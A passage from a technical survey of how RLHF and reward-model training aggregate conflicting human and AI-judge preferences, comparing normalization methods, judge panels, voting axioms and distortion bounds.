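GDPO was designed to preserve information that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response earns neither. GRPO gives the second response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the difference. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both as for earning one.

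Liu and colleagues add a case in which three responses each pass exactly one of the two tests. GDPO would give no learning signal there, contrary to what they say, because the two rewards are exact opposites. Their standardized values cancel, so all the advantages are zero under either method. In voting terms, this is a tie between two members of equal weight, and zero is the right answer.

The experiments mostly favored GDPO, by modest margins:

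| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

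The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. On the mathematics problems, both methods drastically shortened the answers and lost some accuracy, though GDPO lost less. On easier mathematics tests, the two were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on short answers. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. Their explanation is that writing a short answer is much easier than solving the problem, so the model satisfies the length reward first even when its weight is reduced. A developer's stated weights may therefore be a poor measure of the members' actual influence, even after standardization.

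Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Correctness takes priority under this rule because the length reward can no longer favor a wrong answer over a right one.

Standardizing has its own drawback. GDPO gives every member whose scores vary at all equal weight on every prompt, even when those scores barely differ. If a member scores three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, it rates them as practically equal, but standardization spreads its scores as widely as those of a member that rated one response excellent and another dangerous. With pass-or-fail rewards, a pass also counts for more the rarer it is. Its standardized score is +3.9 if one response in sixteen passes, compared with +1 if half of them pass.

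A compromise would be to divide each member's scores by their standard deviation over a large, fixed set of prompts. That removes the arbitrary unit, but a member would still have more influence on prompts where its scores differ widely. The developer should apply any intended weights after this step and state them in the documentation.

### CorrGRPO: the same sum with a different divisor

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) starts from the fact that the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. GRPO divides by the square root of that sum, so a reward on a large scale dominates the divisor as well. In the paper's example with three rewards, one reward's variance is 14.2 out of a total of 15.6, or 91.1%. CorrGRPO replaces every covariance with the corresponding correlation, which does not depend on scale.

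CorrGRPO leaves the summed reward in the numerator unchanged. In Hu and colleagues' example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage in the group becomes 1.7 times as large, and their order and proportions stay the same. They prove that, for any one prompt, the rewards push the model in the same direction as under GRPO. When member 3's scores are multiplied by ten, C still wins under CorrGRPO, and its advantage rises from 1.3 to about 3.8.

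CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt counts. GRPO gives each group of responses the same spread of advantages, whereas under CorrGRPO that spread grows with the spread of the rewards. Prompts on which a large-scale reward varies widely therefore gain weight, which is odd for a method meant to protect small-scale rewards. However, CorrGRPO preserves weights that a developer has deliberately built into the reward scales, which Hu and colleagues present as a benefit.

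Their results are still good. They trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards and measured how often the first attempt solved a problem, averaged over four tests. CorrGRPO beat GRPO at every size, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. For the largest model, the averages were 47.3% with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. At the three smaller sizes, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other. In a test of whether agents could finish tasks while resisting malicious instructions, a combined score rose from 60% to 90% for a 3B model but fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for an 8B model.

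CorrGRPO cannot change the balance between rewards on a given prompt, so its gains must come from something else, such as the size of the updates or which prompts count most. Hu and colleagues suggest that it keeps the model's answers varied for longer, which leaves more room for exploration. A new normalization can therefore improve benchmark scores without making the rewards' influence more equal, and a developer who wants equal influence has to check for it directly. The rewards in both sets of experiments mostly measured qualities like correctness and format, so the results don't show what happens when each ensemble member represents a group of people.

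### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers also have panels of AI judges vote, hoping that models from different companies will offset one another's errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how well this works with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them.

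If n judges have equal weight and the average correlation between their errors is r, then

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If n judges have an average correlation of r, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. This equals n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, five judges would be worth 1.95 votes and even a thousand would be worth less than 2.6, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

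The earlier formula for unequal shares assumed independent voters. For judges with unequal weights w that add up to 1, the two combine as

effective number of votes = 1 / (r + (1 − r) × Σw²)

At Kohli's correlation, three judges with the shares of Ana, Ben and Chloe would be worth 1.49 votes instead of 2.17.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

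Kohli repeated the test on two more datasets of this kind and on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses. RewardBench is the closest of the datasets to preference training. On it, the correlation was 0.440 and the effective number was 1.99. The panel scored 92.7%, and its best single member scored 95.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers.

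The obvious remedies helped little. Rewording the prompt left the effective number almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The most similar pairs were judges from different companies, such as Claude and Gemini at 0.603. Giving accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

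*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) reports a more successful panel, which combined seven models with three prompts each to check facts about products in an online catalog. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority still agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. Three models with one prompt each (91.8%) also beat one model with three prompts (89.9%), so varying the models helped more than varying the prompt wording.

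The comparison with single judges favors the panel, however. For 89% of the products, the researchers accepted the label because the panel's majority matched it, so any judge who disagreed with the majority was counted as wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found 12 mistakes, which suggests the bias is small. The task was also easier than Kohli's, in which a third of the items were those that divided human readers most.

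For a panel used for measurement, an effective number of two means that extra judges hardly reduce the error. For a panel that is supposed to represent people, it suggests that the judges share an outlook, in which case their unanimity is poor evidence that a community would agree. Kohli's "errors" include cases in which a judge sided with a large human minority. If all nine judges side with the majority, the correlation of their errors will not show that no judge represents the minority.

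### Which combiner trains the better model?

Few studies compare combiners by training a model with each. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, provide one such comparison. In their method, a language model learns to answer questions and also to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading the answers. A small judge model applies the rubrics, and a rubric earns a reward if it leads the judge to prefer the better of two answers. The researchers replaced the single judge with five small ones and combined their verdicts in different ways:

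| Combiner | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Trained model, average of 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| Average score | 37.9% | 67.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 66.2% |
| Share of votes, minus a penalty for disagreement | 45.7% | 67.7% |
| Average score gap | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| Average score gap plus a bonus for agreement | 45.1% | 66.2% |

The last two rows also include a reward for correct formatting.

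Li and colleagues say score averaging produced poor rubrics because the judges use the scale differently, which is the same problem as with member 3. This explanation fits the first column of figures but not the second, where averaging did better than majority voting. Using more judges did make some rubrics transfer better. With a judge from another model family that was not used in training, rubrics from the disagreement-penalty version reached 46.2% on a second test, compared with 40.2% for rubrics trained with one judge. Li and colleagues say all the multi-judge versions improved in this way, but the other two they tested did worse than the single-judge version with that judge.

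The single judge's lead is also less reliable than it looks. In another experiment, the researchers used one judge and varied its size. The trained model's average ranged from 66.5% to 69.3%, and a judge with more than twice as many parameters produced the lowest figure. The averages for the different combiners varied less, from 66.2% to 67.7%. Three of the five judges on the panel were also smaller than the single judge they replaced. The panel experiment gives reason to doubt that adding judges helps by itself, but it doesn't show which combiner is best.

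## Checking the rule against voting axioms

An axiom is a requirement that a voting rule should meet on every possible set of ballots. Borda elects B and Copeland elects A from the same thousand comparisons, so a developer needs a reason to prefer one rule. Developers usually find that reason in axioms, and an auditor can test the rule against each one.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

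- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- *Collective ranking*: the rule returns one consistent ranking, so if P is above Q and Q is above R, P is above R.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers P to Q, the result puts P above Q.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of P and Q in the result depends only on how each voter orders P and Q.
- *No dictator*: no single voter's preferences always prevail.

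Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF. Of the five conditions, Borda gives up independence. In the running example, suppose Ben moves C from second place to last, so that his ranking is B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. But A now beats C in 90% of comparisons instead of 60%, which raises its Borda score from 0.60 to 0.75, and it overtakes B at 0.65. (Ben would therefore do better to keep quiet about liking A more than C.)

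Copeland and Kemeny violate independence too, so the theorem doesn't help a developer choose among these rules. It also doesn't show that a rule will fail on a particular dataset. For example, if each person has an ideal point on a scale from brief to detailed and likes answers less the further they are from it, head-to-head majorities never form a cycle.

The theorem covers only rules that return one definite ranking, so a random rule can avoid it. Under random dictatorship, the chance that the drawn contributor puts P above Q equals the total weight of the contributors who do, and depends on nothing else. No single contributor decides every outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat random dictatorship as their main example of a rule that also resists strategic answers.

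Answering at random isn't enough to give a language model these properties. With β = 1 and a starting model that gives each answer equal probability, the trained model in the running example was 0.87 times as likely to answer A as B before Ben's change and about 1.4 times as likely after it, so judgments about C still affect the choice between A and B.

Using scores instead of rankings can also avoid the theorem, but only if annotators provide the scores themselves. If everyone rated responses on a common scale, adding up the ratings would meet every condition, because the order of P and Q would depend only on their own ratings. Training on comparisons also produces scores, but from ordinal judgments, so the theorem still applies to the ranking they imply. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda in effect converts each person's utilities into percentiles before averaging them, which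 flattens extreme preferences. They warn that training on utility ratings, which would preserve those extremes, could be dangerous if it meant catering to the people with the most extreme preferences.

Mishra also applies a theorem by Amartya Sen to RLHF. If at least two people each have the final say over some personal matter, no rule can respect both those rights and unanimous preferences for every possible set of preferences. The conflict arises when people care about each other's personal matters. It could arise between two users who each want to control what the other reads, but not between two who only want to set their own chatbot's tone.

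### Anonymity over comparisons and over people

Anonymity requires that the outcome not depend on which contributor holds which preference. Pooled training meets this condition for comparisons, because shuffling the names attached to them changes nothing, but not for people.

Suppose Ana and Chloe exchange rankings but keep their workloads. Ana's 600 comparisons now favor C, then B, then A, and Chloe's 100 favor A, then B, then C. The group still contains one person with each ranking, but C, which was last before the exchange, now wins with a Borda score of 0.75, ahead of B at 0.65 and A at 0.10.

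Auditors can run a version of this test on real data by fitting a simple preference model to each of two prolific annotators, using each model to relabel the other annotator's comparisons, and retraining the reward model. An easier check is to fit the reward model once with volume weights and once with equal weights per annotator. If the same responses win under both weightings on nearly every prompt, the violation has little practical effect on that dataset.

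Giving each annotator equal weight restores anonymity only when everyone covers the same prompts in the same proportions. Quotas violate anonymity by design, so the sensible test for them is whether two people with the same attributes have the same weight.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

With free scores and even coverage, the standard loss satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers P to Q, then anyone who ranks Q above some third response also ranks P above it, so P has the higher Borda score.

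When annotators judge different pairs, the reward model can reverse a preference they all share. Suppose one annotator ranks P, Q, R from best to worst and another ranks R, P, Q, so both prefer P to Q. If the first judges only Q against R and the second judges only P against R, the data contain only Q beating R and R beating P. The reward model then ranks Q above P.

A reward model with limited capacity can break it even with complete data. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves this for linear reward models, which describe each response by a fixed list of features and learn one weight per feature. A developer gets such a model by freezing a language model and training only a new final layer.

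This example has the same structure as the paper's proof. Responses differ in length and clarity, both measured relative to response R. Two-thirds of annotators value length and clarity equally. The other third want short responses and don't care about clarity.

| Response | Length | Clarity | Value to the two-thirds | Value to the one-third | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | about 0.94 |
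| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | about 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | slightly below 0 |

The larger group ranks the three main responses P, Q, R, and the smaller group ranks them R, Q, P. The scores that best fit this disagreement are evenly spaced, with Q halfway between P and R. Length alone produces that spacing, so the model gives length a weight of about 0.47 and clarity a weight of about zero. Yet most annotators value clarity, and nobody dislikes it.

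R′ is slightly shorter and clearer than R, so everyone prefers it. The model responds mainly to the shorter length and ranks R′ below R. Comparisons between R′ and R increase the weight on clarity, but the two responses are so similar that ranking them correctly reduces the loss only slightly. The paper also adds near-copies of P and Q so that the extra versions of R don't change the balance among P, Q and R.

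The paper constructs a failure like this for every convex loss that penalizes disagreement, including the hinge loss. Training on majority verdicts doesn't prevent it either. Sometimes no linear model can match every verdict, and because the verdicts omit the margins, one that the trained model contradicts may have been unanimous.

### Do larger models avoid the problem?

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

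In the polynomial construction, responses vary in two qualities. Two-thirds of voters care only about the first, and one-third only about the second. The disputed responses lie on lines along which gaining one unit of the first quality means losing two of the second, so the sum of the two falls as the first rises. A reward equal to minus the sum therefore rises in the direction the majority wants, and with the right spacing it fits the disputed comparisons as well as any scores could. But this reward falls when a response gets slightly better on both qualities, a change every voter would welcome.

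These proofs fix the size of the model first and then construct a dataset on which it fails. A network with billions of parameters that sees only a handful of responses per prompt has far more capacity to fit unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers of fixed size, but even a proof would not show how often real reward models fail.

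An auditor can measure that directly by counting the held-out pairs that the reward model ranks the opposite way from several annotators who all agreed. Pairs of similar responses are worth counting separately, since both constructions fail on them. Full agreement is rare among hundreds of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom fits constitutional methods better, where the voters are a few principles. The auditor would then look for pairs in which one response is better on every principle but scores lower.

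### Two repairs and their costs

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule is limited to rankings that some linear reward could produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most head-to-head wins, then fills each later place in the same way. One can compute the ranking by solving a series of small linear programs.

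The rule satisfies unanimity. It also returns the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can produce it. If a majority ranks the same response first, that response wins, and a winning response never loses because someone ranks it higher. However, applying the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which response in each pair the majority prefers, and most datasets have too few labels per pair to show this. The rule also replaces the training loss with a search over a fixed set of responses, which would be a large change to an ordinary pipeline.

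Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss but change the data. Each comparison between two responses corresponds to an arrow from one to the other in feature space. If the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, the trained linear reward satisfies unanimity for every possible pair, including pairs that nobody compared. This holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and many others, provided at least two voters want different things.

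The developer can easily make the arrows equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. Covering directions evenly is harder because it may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and even coverage is not enough without equal length. The theorem also assumes a continuum of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many a finite dataset would need.

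The repair also doesn't make training follow majorities, and it is doubtful that it should. With two principles, strict majority rule would switch entirely from one to the other when their weights crossed 50%, and a developer might prefer a gradual shift.

### When does the majority get its way?

A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always puts a Condorcet winner first. The stricter *pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the head-to-head majorities form a complete ranking, the rule returns that ranking. In the running example, the majorities by volume form the ranking A, B, C.

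The standard loss on individual comparisons fails both, since it ranks B first. It passes when there are only two responses or when the pooled vote shares follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, if scores are unconstrained and all pairs are sampled equally, it still can't rank a Condorcet winner last or a response that loses every contest first. This is because it then ranks responses by Borda score, which averages one half, and a Condorcet winner always scores above that average while a universal loser always scores below it. If an audit finds a universal loser in first place, limited model capacity or uneven sampling is a likely cause.

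Majority verdicts pass both tests when the scores are unconstrained. When the reward must be linear, they pass the stricter test whenever some linear reward can produce the majority ranking. With only one label per pair, the rule passes only with respect to the recorded labels. Nash learning is Condorcet consistent when it has no KL penalty. Random dictatorship and the proportional rule of Kim and colleagues fail by design.

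To test a real reward model, an auditor needs prompts on which several people judged every pair of responses. The auditor then finds the Condorcet winner on each prompt and checks how often the model ranks it first. Narrow majorities need a separate count, because a few more labels could reverse them.

### How common are cycles?

Some prompts have no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle.

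They also prove that, with at least three labelers, cycles become nearly certain and a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses grows. With three labelers, the chance of a Condorcet winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses cut the chance about tenfold. With an even number of labelers, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of responses.

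These results are theorems about labelers who draw their rankings at random, not counts from real data. Some rankings can be more likely than others, but only within fixed limits. Real annotators share many standards. Nearly all prefer a correct answer to gibberish, for example, so no majority cycle will contain both. Cycles are also much rarer when there are few responses. With three labelers, three responses and all six rankings equally likely, only 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6%) form a cycle.

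Sparse labels can also create cycles that don't exist in the population. In the running example, collecting one label per pair did so 24% of the time. Before concluding that cycles reflect real disagreement among annotators, an auditor should simulate labels from the fitted reward model, whose rankings cannot contain a cycle, and count how many cycles appear by chance.

### Cycles that a reward model cannot see

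Whether a cycle shows up also depends on which responses the reward model can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no set of scores could fit, such as cycles.

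In one example, two-thirds of people prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P. A coarse model that can't distinguish P from R has to give them the same score, so it predicts an even split between them when the true split is two to one. A finer model can distinguish all three but still can't match all three majorities, because each requires a score gap of log 2, and the gaps around the cycle would then add up to 3 log 2 when they must add up to zero.

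Dong and colleagues prove that a richer representation lowers the embedding loss but raises a lower bound on the agreement cost. They found the same pattern in simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. The total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size, which they take as a reason not to make it as rich as possible.

That advice doesn't follow from the tradeoff alone. A finer model can always produce the same scores as the coarser model by leaving its extra features unused, so its best possible loss can't be higher. In the three-response example, both models do best by giving every response the same score, and their total losses are equal. If a finer model does worse overall, the cause must be something else, such as overfitting, imperfect training or the paper's limit on score gaps. The practical lesson for auditors is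 that a reward model may appear free of conflict because it has merged the responses people disagree about.

### Near-duplicates

A language model often phrases the same answer in many ways. Ideally, adding a paraphrase would barely change any response's score. Borda doesn't have this property, because it compares each response with the whole pool.

Suppose the pool in the running example contains two paraphrases of B, and annotators split evenly among the three versions. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. Each version of B now wins only 57.5%, because it is compared less often with C, its weakest opponent. B loses its lead because the language model wrote it three times. Two paraphrases of A would also put A ahead. If the versions of B had together kept B's original third of the pool, nothing would have changed.

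Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard loss isn't robust to near-duplicates. In their example, three groups of people hold cyclic preferences over three responses, whose Borda totals are 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41. Duplicating the third response raises the first's total to 2.04 and the second's to 2.14, which puts the second in the lead. Limited reward models are also sensitive to duplicates. In the length and clarity example, adding an exact copy of R to P, Q and R raises the weight on clarity from zero to nearly 0.17.

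Their correction gives each response a *uniqueness weight*. They place the responses in a space where similar texts lie close together, and each response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. The loss on each comparison is then multiplied by the weights of both responses. Take a unit square with responses at three corners:

| Response | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-duplicate |
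|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new response takes most of its weight from the response it resembles, and the other two lose little weight. The reward model then ranks responses by weighted win rate. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the three versions of B share B's third, and B wins again.

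The researchers prove that this makes the learned scores robust if annotators judge nearby responses similarly and the dataset reflects the true vote shares. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and play three types of annotator. Adding near-duplicates changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard loss, while the weighted scores hardly moved. They designed the case to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how often paraphrases distort real training.

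Halpern and colleagues point out that the method depends on the similarity map. Two sentences that differ only in the word "not" may be close together on the map, and the weighting would then treat opposite answers as near-copies. In practice, annotators compare most responses only once, so the vote shares are unknown. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first.

Maximal lotteries handle exact copies well but not near-copies. If a Condorcet winner gets a paraphrase that people prefer by 51 to 49, the paraphrase takes all the probability. This is mostly harmless, since users see almost the same answer. Majority verdicts are more vulnerable. If P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each response has one win, but adding a copy of R gives Q a second win and puts it first.

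Testing for this requires no new annotation. The auditor adds a few paraphrases of one response, gives them the original's labels, refits the reward model and checks whether the scores of unrelated responses have changed.

### What the penalty changes

Most of these results concern reward scores or training without a KL penalty. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats the starting model as an input to the voting rule, alongside the annotators' preferences.

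One axiom they check is *monotonicity*: if a response gains support, its probability should not fall. DPO always satisfies it. Nash learning violates it if and only if the penalty is below a certain bound. A case without a penalty shows why:

| Ranking | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 20% | 40% |
| R, P, Q | 40% | 40% |
| Q, R, P | 20% | 20% |
| Q, P, R | 20% | 0% |

At first, 60% prefer P to Q, 60% prefer Q to R, and 60% prefer R to P. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Then everyone who ranked the responses Q, P, R moves P up to first place. P now beats Q by 80% to 20%, and the other two majorities are unchanged. The new lottery gives P 20%, Q 20% and R 60%. P now has twice as much first-place support but a lower probability, because weakening Q helps R, which beats P.

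A strong enough penalty prevents this, but it can also make a Condorcet winner lose its lead, as A did in the running example. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that a penalty improves the axiomatic properties of maximal lotteries, but that Borda still fails key axioms with one. The paper presents this as an argument for Nash-style training, which is reasonable for a developer who worries about cycles. However, no single penalty setting both gives full monotonicity and guarantees that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability.

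Holliday and colleagues show that DPO fails two axioms about adding voters, *positive involvement* and *negative involvement*. Roughly, adding a voter who ranks a response first should not lower that response's probability, and adding one who ranks it last should not raise it. A rule that multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its Borda count satisfies both axioms. Holliday and colleagues propose a loss that implements this rule after one extra pass over the data to compute the Borda counts.

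With DPO, the order of two training stages doesn't affect the result, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by factors that depend only on that stage's data. With Nash learning, the factors also depend on the current model, so the order can change the result.

Each DPO stage multiplies the odds left by the previous stage, which affects voting weights. Suppose the first stage has 10,000 comparisons of two responses and 60% favor the first, while the second stage has 100 comparisons and 70% favor the second. Suppose also that β = 1, that the responses start out equally likely, and that both stages train to their optimum. The odds of the first response are then (60/40) × (30/70), or 0.64, so the final model gives it a probability of 39%, while pooled training would have given it almost 60%. Each comparison in the small stage therefore counts for far more than one in the large stage,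 so staged DPO violates anonymity even if each comparison is treated as a voter. Stopping the second stage early reduces the effect, but then the weights depend partly on when training stops.

### Weighting schemes and axioms

The table assumes that annotators answer from fixed rankings and spread their comparisons evenly over all pairs, and that there is no KL penalty. Scores are unconstrained unless a row mentions a linear reward. From the fourth row on, annotators have equal weight unless the scheme changes their weights. "Majority consistency" means the pairwise version for rules that return rankings and the Condorcet version for rules that return probabilities. P marks an entry that follows from a proof or a counterexample under these conditions, and A marks one that also needs the assumption in the last column.

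| Scheme | Anonymity over people | Unanimity | Majority consistency | Near-duplicates | Further assumption for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, volume weights | Fails (P) | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | – |
| Standard loss, equal weight per annotator | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | – |
| Standard loss, quota weights | Fails by design (P) | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | – |
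| Standard loss, uniqueness weights | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | Passes (A) | People judge nearby responses similarly |
| Majority verdicts | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | – |
| Standard loss, linear reward, any data | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | – |
| Standard loss, linear reward, balanced data | Passes (P) | Passes (A) | Fails (P) | Not established | Uniform directions and equal lengths |
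| Majority verdicts, linear reward | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | Passes (A) | Fails (P) | A linear reward can produce the majority ranking |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Passes (A) | Not established | A linear reward can produce the majority ranking |
| Nash learning | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Exact copies only (P) | – |
| Random dictatorship | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | Passes, counting copies together (P) | – |
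| Population-proportional rule | Passes (P) | Passes (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | – |
| MaxMin over groups | Fails by design (P) | Passes (A) | Fails (P) | Passes (A) | Each group's scores are accurate and don't depend on the pool |

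## Measuring lost welfare and openness to manipulation

The axioms in the table concern which response wins. They don't cover how much people lose when a worse response wins, or whether annotators have any reason to answer honestly. Both depend on how much information about the strength of people's preferences a rule can get from comparisons.

### Different populations, identical votes

Suppose everyone values each response somewhere between 0 and 1. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and someone choosing between a response worth 1 to them and a response worth 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. One population has two groups:

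| Group | Share of people | Value of P | Value of Q | How often they pick P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 18.7% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Mild preference | 81.3% | 0 | 0.1 | 38.7% |
| Everyone (average) | 100% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 50% |

P is worth more than twice as much as Q on average, but the vote is a tie. A second population has the same preferences with P and Q swapped, so the vote is still a tie but Q is the better response. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only vote shares, so they must treat the two populations alike. A million more anonymous comparisons would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

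The cause is again that choice probabilities flatten out as the stakes grow. The first group has ten times as much at stake as the second, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 11).

### What a second answer or a stopwatch adds

Suppose each annotator judges the pair twice, without remembering the first answer. In the first population, 61% of people would repeat their answer, compared with 50% if everybody were indifferent. The developer would learn that some people feel strongly despite the tie, but not which side they are on, because P twice and Q twice are equally common. A third answer would help, because 23% would pick P all three times and 19% would pick Q all three times.

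Shirali and colleagues use a second comparison by the same annotator to correct DPO's loss. They describe the result as an approximate, first-order improvement. This fits the example, because a second answer shows how much people differ, which is often useful but not always enough. If every type of annotator judges every pair, a loss of this kind can find the policy that is best on average, but only if it discards the comparisons on which types disagree. They prove that no such loss can use those comparisons. To use all the data, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average them, which takes more computation and storage.

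Response times can also be used to measure the strength of preferences. In the model behind *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary, so strong preferences produce quick decisions. Weighting each choice by a function of its response time gives an estimate that converges on the population's average preference, even when the choices are anonymous. In the example, the quick answers would mostly favor P. But when the responses being compared are long, annotators spend much of their time reading, so a developer would need to separate reading time from deciding time.

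### Distortion

A rule's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A rule with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the achievable average utility, while a distortion of 1 means that none is ever lost. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated bounds on the distortion of standard training and Nash learning.

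The bounds depend on *precision*, which is how reliably people's choices follow their preferences. At precision γ, someone picks a response worth 1 to them over a response worth 0 with probability 1 / (1 + e^−γ). The paper calls this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty. When precision is low, people with little at stake pick the response they like less more often than people with a lot at stake, so vote shares partly reflect how strong preferences are. This information disappears when precision is high, because even people with mild preferences choose consistently.

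If there are many responses and each annotator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(γ/2) × (1 + e^−γ) / (1 − e^−γ)

The proof extends the example above. A minority loves one response, everyone else mildly prefers all the others, and the groups' sizes make every pair of responses tie. Because of the ties, a rule can't identify the response the minority loves, and when there are many responses it will nearly always pick a different one. If each annotator makes several comparisons, a rule that uses patterns in each person's answers might identify that response. Borda and maximal lotteries don't use those patterns, so the bound still applies to them.

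Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. At equilibrium, its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy that the KL limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that no policy can win half of its comparisons against one whose average utility is higher by more than the factor above. The guarantee holds for any way of sampling the pairs, any starting model and any KL limit.

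For standard training without a KL penalty, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of Nash learning's bound:

| Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Precision γ | Nash learning | Standard training without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | At most 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | At most 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | At most 11.97 |

The true worst case for standard training is always higher than Nash learning's figure. At high precision, it is at least about γ, which is twice Nash learning's figure.

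With a KL limit, standard training can do much worse. Here is a small version of the paper's construction, at 99% reliability:

| Group | Share of people | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone (average) | 100% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

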